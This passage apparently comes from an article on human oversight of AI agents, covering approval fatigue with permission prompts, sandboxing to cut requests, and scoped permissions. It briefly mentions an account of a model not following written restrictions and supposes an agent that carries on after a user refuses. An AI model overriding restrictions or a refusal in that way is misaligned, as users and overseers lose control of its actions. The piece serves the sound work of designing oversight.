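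Anthropic and Microsoft give nearly the same instruction about restrictions, but the October account shows that writing it down does not ensure that a model follows it. At least one of the models involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released before Anthropic published the constitution, so the account isn't a clean test of that document. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training and plans to apply a revised version from 2027.

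### When people approve without reading

Making agents ask more often may not help, because people who receive too many requests stop reading them. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. But a harmful request looks like the hundreds before it. Radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare, and a programmer who has approved 200 sensible commands may similarly miss a harmful one.

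Many users eventually stop answering individual approval requests. In the February study, new users let Claude act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, which suggests that many had moved from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in. That can be a better use of attention if they are watching and the harmful step is slow enough to stop.

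Approval without reading also undermines KnowNo, whose guarantee depends on the person answering correctly. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, a robot sorting toy food asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) traces some over-asking to poor scores, which leave too many actions above the threshold. It proposes that the model first list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning is. This improved the scores, so the robot asked less often, and the correct action usually stayed above the threshold.

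Designers can also remove the requests that don't need a person. In Anthropic's internal use, confining Claude Code to a restricted area of the computer, where it could do little damage, cut permission requests by 84%. If 1 request in 1,000 had been harmful and all the removed requests were harmless, about 1 in 160 of the remaining requests would be harmful.

The remaining requests, like the questions a car sends to a remote agent, should state what will happen next. Jarmak recommends extending an agent's freedom for one type of action at a time, so a good record at editing files would not give it permission to delete them. She also distinguishes a review that only records an objection from one that blocks the action. If an agent can carry on after the user refuses, reading the request carefully doesn't help the user control what the agent does.
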